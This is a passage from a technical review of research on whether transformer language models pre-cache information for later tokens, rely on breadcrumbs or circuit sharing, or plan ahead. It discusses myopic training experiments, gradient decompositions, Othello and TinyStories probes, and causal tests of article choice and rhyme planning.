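| Probability that the switch is on | Myopic training | Normal training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
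| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

At $p = 0.3$, the myopic model's loss is more than 300 times the normal model's, and the activity of its individual neurons suggests that it crudely computes all ten sines at once. At $p = 1$, the myopic model does no better than answering zero.

This shows that transformers can learn to pre-cache and that myopic training prevents it, at least in this task. Because Wu and colleagues designed the task to require pre-caching, the result doesn't show how often real text requires it.

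### Multiplication and filler tokens

Multiplication is a less artificial task. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on ten million products of numbers with up to eight digits. They made each digit a separate token, reversed the digits so the units came first, and padded every number with zeros to the same length. With padding to four digits, for example, 62 becomes "2 6 0 0". An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

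Both models got nearly all the products of short numbers right and failed completely on the longest, but they differed on lengths in between. When the first number had four digits and the second eight, the normal model got 99% right and the myopic model 26%. A model can't predict the next digit in the question, because the digits are random. A normal model can use the question's positions to start on the multiplication, whereas myopic training gives a model no incentive to.

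The order of the numbers also matters. With eight digits first and four second, the normal model's accuracy was only 51% and the myopic model's 41%. This may be because the model can start computing partial products only once the second number starts. If the second number is longer, the model has more positions at which to prepare, and each involves only a four-digit number. The results fit this explanation, but Wu and colleagues didn't test it.

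In another experiment, Wu and colleagues limited the numbers to five digits and padded them with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The additional zeros carry no information but give the model more positions at which to compute. The normal model improved with the longer padding and got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that it computed nothing useful at the zeros and that the longer input made the relevant digits harder for attention to find.

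They suggest that myopic training could improve safety, because a myopic model may be unable to use meaningless filler tokens for hidden computation. They also argue that a model might be easier to interpret if everything it computes directly serves the next prediction. Such a model could still plan, for example by choosing "an" because it expects "accountant" to follow.

A model may not learn pre-caching even when its training allows it. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a model that computes the products of pairs of digits in its early layers, stores them at particular positions and retrieves them in later layers when it needs them for the answer. Its training began with written intermediate steps and gradually removed them. A standard model never developed this structure, and researchers could decode the running sums from the successful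 model's hidden states but not from the standard model's. Presumably the written steps helped because the model at first had to predict each intermediate result as a token, which gave it an immediate reason to compute that result.

### GPT-2 on ordinary text

To measure the gap on natural language, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading comprehension dataset, cutting each passage to 64 tokens. They trained one model normally, one myopically, and one locally myopic model that used the frozen normal model's representations of earlier tokens. A fourth had the same architecture, but they set the keys and values from earlier positions to zero, so it could use only the current token.

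| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the normal model gives the correct token about 13% more probability in the geometric mean. Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss much more, by 2.05 for the normal model and 1.93 for the myopic model. The myopic model therefore gets 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training never rewarded one position for helping another. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models of this size do little deliberate preparation and rely mostly on breadcrumbs.

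The 94% overstates how much the breadcrumbs contribute, though. Each hidden state starts out as the vector for its own token, so later positions could get a lot of information about the context from the identities of earlier tokens, without any features the model computed at those positions. A better baseline would give each position access to the identities of earlier tokens but nothing computed from them. The improvement from that baseline to 3.40 would be the contribution of breadcrumbs, and the improvement from 3.40 to 3.28 would be that of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues didn't train such a model, so the size of the first improvement is unknown.

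The average also combines two opposite effects. On a sample of 100,000 tokens from books, the myopic model did better at the start of each 64-token window, where it had few earlier tokens to use and could devote all its computation to predicting the next one. It soon fell behind as the context grew. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of pre-cached information from earlier positions. If so, 64-token sequences are poorly suited to detecting pre-caching, because an average position has only about 32 tokens before it, while current models process thousands.

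### How a model can pre-cache without a large gap

A normally trained model may pre-cache even when the gap is small. Wu and colleagues partly address this problem with the local myopia bonus, which is 3.28 − 3.26 = 0.02 for GPT-2. The normal model therefore appears to give up very little accuracy on the next token for the sake of later ones, so it is unlikely that a large bonus and a large malus are cancelling out.

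The estimate is imprecise, however. The bonus is defined using the best possible second model, and one pass through the training data may not produce it, so the true bonus could be higher. On the other hand, the second model could use well-developed hidden states from the start of training, while the normal model had to learn its own, and some of the 0.02 may come from that advantage. Wu and colleagues report a single loss for each model, so it is hard to know how much a difference of 0.02 means.

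More importantly, the local bonus measures preparation only when it worsens a position's own prediction. Suppose a position has room for both feature A, which helps its own prediction, and feature C, which reduces the later loss by 0.30. Without C, the later position could do the work itself and reduce the loss by 0.29. Normal training would lead the model to store C. The local bonus would be zero, because storing C displaces nothing, and the myopia gap would be only 0.01. But the model would still be pre-caching C, and deleting C from its hidden state might seriously harm the later prediction, because the trained model may never have learned to do that work at the later position.

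Averaging over all tokens can also hide a large disadvantage at a few of them. An average gap of 0.12 could come from a small disadvantage at every token, or from a disadvantage of 3 at 4% of tokens and none anywhere else. In the second case, at the tokens where preparation mattered, the myopic model would assign the correct token a probability about twenty times lower than the ordinary model would. The multiplication results show how large a local effect can be. Long products are rare in web text, so even complete failure on them would hardly change a model's average loss on that text.

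On the other hand, the 0.12 gap could overstate the advantage of pre-caching for GPT-2. Myopic training may be slower because it discards part of the gradient, in which case a longer run might narrow the gap.

### Does the gap grow with model size?

Wu and colleagues then tested eight models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Ten million sequences of 64 tokens were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from Pythia's published, normally trained weights and continued training each model both normally and myopically. From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, the gap in loss between normal and myopic training increased with model size. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models.

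This result is difficult to interpret because each model started with whatever pre-cached features it had learned in its original training. Myopic training stops reinforcing these features, but it doesn't remove them unless something more useful for the next token takes their place. Any that survive would make the gap look too small. But a model that loses them may need more than 640 million tokens to find another way to make the same predictions, which would make the gap look too large.

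The training settings also varied with model size. All the models saw the same data, but the larger ones used smaller batches and so were updated many more times. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so multiplying it by the number of updates gives a rough idea of how far training could move the weights.

| Model | Learning rate | Sequences per update | Updates | Learning rate × updates |
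|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.0004 | 512 | 19,531 | 7.8 |
| 70M | 0.00012 | 512 | 19,531 | 2.3 |
| 410M | 0.00012 | 256 | 39,063 | 4.7 |
| 1B | 0.00012 | 128 | 78,125 | 9.4 |
| 2.8B | 0.00008 | 64 | 156,250 | 12.5 |

The last column increases more than fivefold between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the same range over which the gap grows. At each size, the normal and myopic versions had identical settings, so the comparison is fair. But the more the weights change during training, the more likely a myopic model is to lose the features it started with. Part of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from the training settings. Training models of every size myopically from scratch would avoid this problem.

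Other results don't settle whether size is responsible. Rofin and colleagues found a myopia gap of 0.76 in tiny models trained on children's stories, so the gap depends on more than size. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning ability increases with size in Qwen3 models, but better planning doesn't necessarily mean more pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues also measured the gradient directly at published checkpoints from the original training of Pythia-410M. They separated it into a myopic part, from the diagonal entries, and a future part, from the entries above the diagonal. The myopic part was consistently larger, and they conclude that the effect on the next token dominates training.

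This is weak evidence about what the model learns. A gradient's size at one step doesn't determine its effect over a whole run, because small gradients in a constant direction can add up to more than large ones that keep changing direction. At a minimum of the total loss, the two parts of the gradient must cancel, so they would be equally large however much the model pre-cached.

### Separating preparation from prediction

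Since 2024, nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on larger models. In the closest later work, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) keeps the incentive to prepare but separates preparation from prediction. It inserts an extra token after every real one and has the model make its predictions at the extra tokens. Later positions can read the state at an extra token only for the next 64 tokens in most experiments, while the states at real tokens remain available. Most of the training signal from later losses therefore goes to the real tokens, so the states at the extra tokens can be used mainly to predict the next token.

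Monea and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch on 20 billion tokens of educational web text, with a context of 4,096 tokens. The separated models had a lower loss than standard ones at every size, and the advantage grew with size. But the extra tokens also give a model an additional step of computation before each prediction. To control for this, they trained a version with the same extra tokens and amount of computation, in which the extra token both made the prediction and stored information for later positions.

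| Parameters | Reduction in loss against a standard model | Reduction in loss against the control |
|---|---|---|
| 53M | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 131M | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 379M | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 831M | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 1.68B | 0.068 | 0.020 |

Separating the two roles has a real but small benefit. Compared with the control, the benefit stays at about 0.02 across a thirtyfold range of model sizes, although Monea and colleagues expect the advantage to keep growing in larger models. The growth in the middle column comes from the additional computation, which also helps the control more as models get larger. Repeated runs of the 131-million-parameter model with different random seeds, on half the data, gave a difference of 0.015, too large to put down to chance.

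The 0.02 is close to GPT-2's local myopia bonus. Both numbers relate to how much next-token prediction suffers when the same hidden state also prepares for later tokens, although the models, data and methods differ. Because the benefit is constant across model sizes, there is no sign that the two roles compete more in larger models. Larger models could still pre-cache more, since a larger hidden state may have room for more preparation without harming the next prediction.

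Monea and colleagues also tested how much their models depend on information from far back. They restricted the trained models to the stored states of the most recent 64 tokens. The loss rose in both versions, but by 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated models as in the control. So a model relies more on states over 64 tokens old when it has somewhere to prepare without disturbing its predictions. Wu and colleagues' sequences were too short to cover that distance.

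## Circuit sharing: features learned at one position and computed at all

Myopic training keeps later losses from shaping earlier computation, but every position still uses the same weights. Training strengthens a computation that lowers the loss at one position, and the model then performs it at other positions too, even where it doesn't help. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. In *On the Emergence of "Useless" Features in Next Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn had already described three mechanisms by which features develop, to explain why models compute features that appear useless for predicting the next token. They count a feature as useless at a position if some optimal predictor of the next token doesn't compute it.

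The representation of Austin at "Texas" could arise this way. In a table of state capitals, "Austin" comes directly after "Texas", so looking up the capital at "Texas" helps predict the next token. Weights trained on such tables might also perform the lookup at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", where the next token is "is". The "Austin" in that sentence would have played no part in training the lookup.

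Because all positions share the same weights, training adds up a feature's effects over all of them. If a feature lowers the loss by 0.2 at each of ten positions and raises it by 0.05 at each of twenty others, the total loss still falls by 1. Training will keep the feature at all thirty positions unless the model learns to tell the two kinds of position apart.

### Splitting the gradient at one hidden state

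To separate the three sources, Rofin and colleagues choose a position $i$ and a layer $k$ and ask which parts of the gradient pass through the hidden state $h_i^k$. They block the gradient as in myopic training, but only at this one state. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and $\ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ the same loss with the stop in place. The two are equal in value, and their gradients differ by exactly what passes through $h_i^k$. The three parts are

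$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla \ell_i - \nabla \ell_i^{\mathrm{sg}},\\
\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla \ell_j - \nabla \ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big),\\
\text{shared} &= \sum_{j}\nabla \ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}} .
\end{aligned}$$

The three parts sum exactly to the total gradient because the terms with the stop-gradient cancel. Losses before position $i$ can't depend on $h_i^k$, so they appear only in the shared part.

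Take the tokens "in", "New" and "York" again, and choose the state at "New".

| | Gradient through the state at "New" | Gradient that bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on "New" | none | shared |
| Loss on "York" | direct | shared |
| Loss on "City" | pre-cached | shared |

The loss on "York" has a shared part because attention above layer $k$ can read the state at "in" without going through the chosen state.

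The triangular table of Wu and colleagues sorts the gradient by the position where the computation takes place. The direct part of this split instead includes everything that reaches the loss on "York" through the state at "New", including the results of computation at "in" that attention in the lower layers has passed on. A feature can therefore count as direct even though it relies on preparation at an earlier position. For example, when an induction head reads the second "K", the feature "7 comes next" is direct, but the model can compute it only because the state at "7" recorded that the previous token was "K".

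The shared part covers everything that bypasses the chosen state, including pre-caching at other positions. If the chosen state is the one at "New", and attention at "York" reads the state at "in" to help predict "City", that counts as shared, even though it is pre-caching at "in". So a large shared part doesn't show that the feature helps predict the next token at any position.

### Removing sharing and measuring each part

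Untied training removes sharing between two stretches of text. Rofin and colleagues choose a position $m$ and use one set of weights before it and another after it. The second set can still read the keys and values that the first set produced. In ordinary untied training, gradients from later losses also reach the first set, so pre-caching remains possible. If the training is also myopic, nothing after $m$ affects the first set. They compare this to a patient whose brain hemispheres can't communicate. Sharing continues within each stretch, since all positions there use the same weights.

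Untied and myopic training show what happens when one source is missing. To find out how much each source contributed to a feature in an ordinary training run, Rofin and colleagues use a measure they call integrated influence. It requires the finished model, with weights $\theta^*$, and a feature direction $w$ from a linear probe trained on that model. At any point in training, the feature mismatch is

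$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle w, h_\theta\rangle - \langle w, h_{\theta^*}\rangle\big)^2 ,$$

where $h_\theta$ is the hidden state that the current weights produce for a text and $h_{\theta^*}$ the one that the final weights produce. The influence of a gradient part $G$ is the rate at which the mismatch changes along it,

$$I(G) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} R(\theta + \varepsilon G)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = \langle \nabla_\theta R,\, G\rangle .$$

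Training moves against the gradient, so a part with positive influence brings the feature closer to its final strength. For instance, if a feature has strength 0 now and will end at 2, the mismatch is 2. If the direct part raises the strength by 0.01 in one training step and the pre-cached part raises it by 0.03, they reduce the mismatch by about 0.02 and 0.06 respectively. Each part's integrated influence is the sum of its contributions over the whole run, and together these sums roughly equal the mismatch at the start.

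This takes two training runs. The first produces the final model and the probes, and the second repeats it with the same random seed and data order while computing the influences. Saving every gradient from the first run would avoid the repetition but take far too much storage. The models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that averages gradients over recent steps and scales the update for each weight. Rofin and colleagues keep a separate average for each of the three parts of the gradient and apply the same scaling to all of them, so the parts still add up to the actual update.

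Integrated influence describes how a feature developed during training. It can't show whether the feature would have appeared without one of the parts, because the others might have produced it more slowly. Training without that part tests this better, and the experiments on small tasks use both methods.

### Features in random text

In Rofin and colleagues' Majority task, a model reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then has to produce the most frequent one ten times, or any of the most frequent if several tie. The relevant feature is "the most frequent token so far", which is useless through the first nine tokens because the next token is random, and becomes useful at the tenth. In Conditioned Majority, described earlier, the model instead has to produce the tokens that most often followed "A", and the relevant feature is "the preceding token is A".

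They trained two-layer models on both tasks with ten random seeds. The untied versions used separate weights for the two halves. The table shows how often the models predicted the first token of the second half correctly.

| Task | Normal | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Conditioned Majority | 99% | 100% | 76% | 76% |

Since the normal models score nearly 100% despite frequent ties, the scoring must accept any of the tied tokens. By a rough calculation, random guessing on Conditioned Majority would succeed about half the time, so 76% is a modest result.

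In Majority, probes recovered the feature from the first half least reliably when training was both myopic and untied. Restoring either pre-caching or sharing improved recovery. With only sharing restored, the model still represents the leading token at first-half positions, where it has no use for the feature and no later loss rewards computing it. The representation must therefore come from sharing with the second half, where the feature helps predict the next token. Integrated influence in the normal models is consistent with this, since the shared part was dominant in the first half and stopped being dominant at the tenth token, where the feature first becomes useful.

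Sharing can therefore produce look-ahead by itself. After eight of the ten tokens, the token in the lead will probably still lead at the end, so a state that represents it gives information about the tokens from the eleventh on, even though the ninth is still random. Rofin and colleagues didn't test whether probes could predict the tokens from the eleventh on, but probes should do better than chance wherever the feature is present.

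Circuit sharing can't help with Conditioned Majority. The feature "the preceding token is A" doesn't help predict the next token in either half, so a model can't learn it directly at one position and reuse it at others. The myopic models fail on this task whether or not their weights are tied. In Majority, by contrast, even the myopic untied model can do well, presumably because the second set of weights can count the tokens from their identities without relying on the first.

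### Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing tiles they enclose. Earlier studies had recovered the board from the hidden states of models that were given only a list of moves and predicted the next legal one. Later studies found this representation of the board fragile, especially for boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues wanted to explain both results.

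They trained a six-layer transformer on about five million games of random legal moves and fitted linear probes to predict the contents of each square. They call an occupied square useful if flipping its tile would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. A square that is useless now can become useful three moves later. The probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew in later layers.

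The 95% confidence intervals for integrated influence show where the difference comes from.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the influences of pre-caching and sharing are positive. The model represents these squares because of those two influences, but less well because the direct one is missing. Rofin and colleagues present pre-caching and sharing together as the explanation, but sharing appears to contribute more. The midpoint of its interval is 6.4, compared with 1.8 for pre-caching, although the two intervals just overlap.

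But removing pre-caching did more damage than one would expect from these figures. Myopic Othello models trained less stably and never matched the normal model's performance, and probes recovered much less of the board from them. This is probably because the shared part includes pre-caching at other positions. If the model learned to track a square at move 24 because that helps with move 30, this counts as shared influence on the same feature at move 20, but myopic training removes the signal at both moves.

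The experiment used a single random seed, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. They also cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move, and neighboring squares in the same game depend heavily on one another. When Rofin and colleagues plotted individual squares, the results were noisy and changed over the course of the game. Direct influence tended to decline relative to pre-caching in later moves, but they say firm conclusions about this trend would need more experiments.

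### Small models of children's stories

For their experiment on natural language, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. They used ten random seeds, and the difference in loss between myopic and normal training was much larger than the variation between seeds. They conclude that generating coherent text requires pre-caching, although the loss doesn't directly measure the quality of generated stories.

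The twenty grammatical features were ten parts of speech and ten grammatical relations, and probes recovered them about equally well from both kinds of model. Direct influence on these features was significantly greater than pre-cached influence at all four layers of the normal models, which fits the idea that next-token prediction alone can teach simple grammar. But the comparison leaves out the shared part, so it doesn't show that each feature is useful at every position where it appears. A feature for nouns might help a lot after "the", where it limits what can follow, but hardly at all in the middle of a fixed phrase.

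A token's position in the story is harder to compute, because each excerpt starts at a random point and the model has to infer the position from the content. Direct influence on this feature was greater than pre-cached influence in the first layer, smaller in the second and third, and greater by a borderline margin in the fourth. Pre-caching began to contribute only partway through training, which Rofin and colleagues take as a hint that a circuit using the feature had formed by then.

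### Why the gap is larger than GPT-2's

On TinyStories, the normal model gives the correct token more than twice as much probability as the myopic model does, in the geometric mean. With GPT-2 small, the normal model gives it only 13% more than the myopic one. The two experiments used excerpts of the same length but differed in almost everything else.

| | GPT-2 small, MS MARCO | Small model, TinyStories |
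|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers in each hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Weights in the layers | about 85 million | about 0.8 million |
| Training tokens | up to 290 million, seen once | up to 66 million, in about four passes |
| Normal loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |

Model size could make the gap larger or smaller. A four-layer model has few steps for working something out when it is needed, so results from earlier positions should be more valuable. But the gap grew with size among the Pythia models, which suggests a smaller gap here. The data may matter too. Children's stories constantly repeat names and phrases, so a model gains a lot by copying from earlier in the text, which induction heads do using information stored at earlier positions. However, MS MARCO passages also contain repetition, and neither study measured how much of its gap comes from repeated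 words.

Training length may also affect the gap between the normal and myopic models. The TinyStories models received only 1,000 updates. The myopic models were behind from very early on, and the gap after 1,000 updates may be partly due to their learning more slowly. A longer run could narrow the gap, or widen it if the normal models went on to develop more circuits that depend on stored information.

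The implementation may also be responsible. Wu and colleagues stop the gradient before attention computes the keys and values, so the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ still learn from earlier tokens. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the keys and values have been computed, except for those of the current token. Taken literally, this cuts off most of the training signal for the two matrices. If position $i$ gives position $j$ an attention weight of $a_{ij}$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at $i$ with respect to attention's output, the gradients for $W_V$ are

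$$\underbrace{\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, g_i h_j^{\top}}_{\text{stop before the values}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{a_{ii}\, g_i h_i^{\top}}_{\text{stop after the values}} .$$

If attention is spread evenly, the second version keeps only one of 31 terms at the 31st token. The model could still learn where to direct its attention, through its queries, and how to use what attention returns. But it would learn what to extract from a token only from cases where that token is the current one. This would make the model worse at both reading the context and preparing for later tokens, so the gap would make pre-caching look more important than it is.

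The success of the myopic models on Majority doesn't rule this out. In the second half of that task, the current token is itself a correct answer, so a value matrix trained only on current tokens would learn to pass on their identity. Averaging evenly over all tokens would then reveal the most frequent one. Rofin and colleagues also describe their method as the one Wu and colleagues proposed, so the difference may be only in the wording. Their published code would show which version they ran. Training the same small model on both datasets, with the gradient stopped in each of the two places, would show how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the method.

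### Whether shared features count as breadcrumbs

Ordinary myopic training still allows circuit sharing, because it sums the next-token losses from all positions to update one set of weights. A feature in a myopic model must help predict the next token at some position, or be a side effect of something that does, but it needn't help at the position where a researcher finds it. The myopic GPT-2, for example, makes good use of context, but some of the features it uses from earlier positions may have been useless there and computed only because they are useful elsewhere.

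Wu and colleagues formally state the breadcrumbs hypothesis as the claim that the myopia gap is small. Such features count as breadcrumbs under that definition, because anything they contribute to later predictions lowers the myopic model's loss. This applies only to sharing that starts from next-token losses. If a feature instead spreads from a position where the model pre-cached it, myopic training removes it. Wu and colleagues also define an untied version of the gap, in which each position has its own weights, trained only on that position's loss. Sharing is impossible in that version, but their GPT-2 experiment used tied weights.

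Rofin and colleagues attribute look-ahead to predictions at different positions needing similar features. Read naturally, this explanation excludes sharing. Early in the Majority task, predicting the next token needs no features at all, and the model represents the leading token there only because a later prediction needs it and the weights are the same at every position. The explanation could be stretched to cover any feature that next-token prediction requires at some position, but it would then no longer explain why the feature is present at a position that doesn't need it. Wu and colleagues informally describe breadcrumbs as features that most benefit the current prediction, which excludes sharing for the same reason.

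Evidence against pre-caching therefore does not establish breadcrumbs in this second sense, because look-ahead could also come from shared features. In Othello and Majority, the shared part can be larger than either the pre-cached part or the directly learned part. For models too large to retrain, Rofin and colleagues replace integrated influence with a ratio, $Q(w)$, which compares pre-caching only with direct learning and leaves out sharing.

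## Implicit planning and the causal tests for it

Planning concerns what a feature does when the trained model generates text, so researchers can test for it without retraining the model. They change a hidden state partway through a text and see which later words change.

### Two causal conditions

Hanna and Ameisen, who call implicit planning "latent planning", set two conditions. For an input of $n$ tokens, the model must have a representation of a token or concept $t$ that

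1. causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$, and
2. causes it to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning words that $t$ can naturally follow.

They call the first forward planning and the second backward planning. A representation of "accountant" meets both conditions if it makes the model write "an" and then "accountant". If the model wrote "an auditor" instead, the representation would have influenced the article without producing "accountant", so it would fail the first condition. The Austin feature at "Texas" meets only the first condition.

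Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a procedure. Suppose the model is about to write the token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. An SAE feature with direction $w$ encodes the later token if the output decoder, applied to $w$ alone, ranks $y_m$ among its top few tokens. The researchers subtract a multiple of $w$ from the hidden state, $h \to h - \alpha w$, and let the model continue. They count the feature as planning if $y_n$ changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ no longer appears. If the feature affects $y_m$ only at the step just before the model writes it, they call this improvisation.

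This definition, read literally, excludes "an accountant", because no token comes between the article and the noun. It also doesn't require the intermediate words to lead up to $y_m$. Deleting a recipe feature would probably change the next word and several after it, and "flour" might never appear, so an ordinary topic feature could count as a plan. Hanna and Ameisen's second condition is stricter, but because they allow $t$ to be a concept, a feature for recipes in general might still satisfy it.

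Other researchers use the word "planning" much more loosely. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes on models' representations of a prompt. The probes could predict properties of the whole response, including its length, the characters in a story and the final answer to a multiple-choice question, and the paper calls this planning. Hanna and Ameisen replied to that usage with their story-animal experiment, in which probes succeeded but swapping the hidden states rarely changed the animal.

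Ma and Rui say that a position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read a later word there much better than at other positions. They call the position a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its hidden state redirects the output. These terms distinguish information the position contains from information the model uses, but they cover only forward planning, since neither concerns the words between that position and the later word.

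### From "accountant" to "an"

Choosing an English indefinite article requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun that determines the choice.

Hanna and Ameisen traced this choice in Qwen-3 models with transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs a hidden state, whereas a transcoder takes the input $h$ of a feed-forward network and reproduces that network's output,

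$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} ,$$

where nearly all entries of $z$ are zero and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. Each non-zero entry is an active feature, and the researchers can calculate how much it directly raises or lowers each feature in later layers. The result is a map of the computation, called a feature circuit.

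In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit at "is", features for accountants activate features that raise the probability of the token "accountant" or its beginning, "acc". These activate features that raise the probability of "an". The model then writes "an", followed by "accountant".

The table shows how often each model predicted "an" when it was correct, and how many features for the upcoming noun were active.

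| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Features for the noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | none, since they always predict "a" | seldom any |
| 4B and 8B | intermediate, rising with size | many fewer when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14B | above 0.8 | many in both cases |

All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but this means little because "a" is much more common, and a model can do well by always choosing it.

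Smaller models may represent the later word without using it to choose the earlier one. In another task, the prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the correct continuation was "is 1". Models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog". Forward planning therefore seems to develop before backward planning.

To test whether the noun features drive the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in examples that a model got right. The probability of "an" fell where it was the correct article. In examples that a model got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five. This greatly increased the probability of "an" where it was correct, including in the 4B and 8B models, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, so almost all the evidence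 for planning comes from cases in which the model has to override its default of "a".

The direction for "accountant" might also happen to resemble the output direction for "an", so that strengthening the first would make "an" more likely without any plan. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The intervention hurt as often as it helped, so the effect depends on the intermediate features for articles. They also considered whether the model stores "an accountant" as one long word. This is hard to rule out for common nouns, but much less plausible for "is 1", where the number depends on a calculation.

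Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the same choice but started from the sound of the noun. In three models with between one and three billion parameters, they trained a linear classifier on the input vectors for tokens to separate words that start with a vowel sound from those that start with a consonant sound. They trained it only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions correctly in the three models. After they removed the classifier's direction, $d$, from the vectors, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation.

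They then fitted a Future Lens map, $W_\ell$, from the hidden state that predicts the article to the later state that predicts the noun. They constrained the matrix to be orthogonal, which means that it only rotates or reflects vectors and that its transpose reverses it. This let them carry the sound direction back to the earlier position:

$$s_\ell = \frac{W_\ell^{\top} d}{\lVert W_\ell^{\top} d\rVert} .$$

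At that position they replaced the hidden state's component along $s_\ell$ with its average for the other article. In the most responsive layers, this flipped the model's first choice in roughly 84 to 90% of the examples, of which 1,000 began with "a" and 1,000 with "an".

This is good evidence that the direction affects the article, but weaker evidence that the model forecasts a noun and then checks its sound. The effect was strongest in late layers, where the model may already have chosen the article, so $s_\ell$ may partly represent that choice. Comparing $s_\ell$ with the difference between the output vectors for "an" and "a" would show how much they overlap. The experiment also measured only the article, so it doesn't show that changing the forecast changes the noun. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the experiment doesn't identify the exact computation.

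Kim and Lee's models are smaller than the Qwen-3 model that reliably writes "an", but the two studies selected their examples differently. Kim and Lee used Wikipedia passages in which the model had already predicted both the article and the noun correctly. Hanna and Ameisen also counted failures, so they could observe that small models always write "a". A small model can use an upcoming noun in the passages where it predicts both words correctly and still fail on most definitions.

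Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found an effect on articles in an even wider range of models. They asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale", averaged the hidden states at the question mark for each noun, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the hidden states for a question about one noun made the other noun a more likely answer and shifted the articles to match. This happened in all 23 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. But the prompts included two solved examples, one with each article, and the researchers had selected questions that small models answered well. Shifting how often "an" appears is also easier than predicting it correctly most of the time.

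Steering at the question mark has a further problem. Questions about whales and elephants differ in subject, so the average difference between their activations may encode the sea and the savannah as well as the two answers. Adding that difference could have the same effect as editing the question. The model might then work out both the noun and its article at the next few positions, without having stored any answer at the question mark.

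### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet could reveal a longer plan. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, and a good poet writes the words in between so that the rhyme sounds natural. A model could do the same, or it could write whatever fits and look for a rhyme only at the end.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Maar and colleagues, features for "rabbit" were already active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed both the last word and the phrase leading up to it, as Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions require. The researchers also inserted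 features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that met their definition of planning. Features for the sounds in "grab it" and for compulsion, as in "had to", combined to produce "habit" only at the last step. A model can therefore produce a rhyme that fits its line this well without planning it.

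Maar and colleagues extended the test to their 23 models with a simpler method. They had another model write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and used 85 of each for calculating steering vectors. To turn a rhyme from family $A$ into one from family $B$, they added

$$v_{A\to B} = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_B - \bar h_A\big)$$

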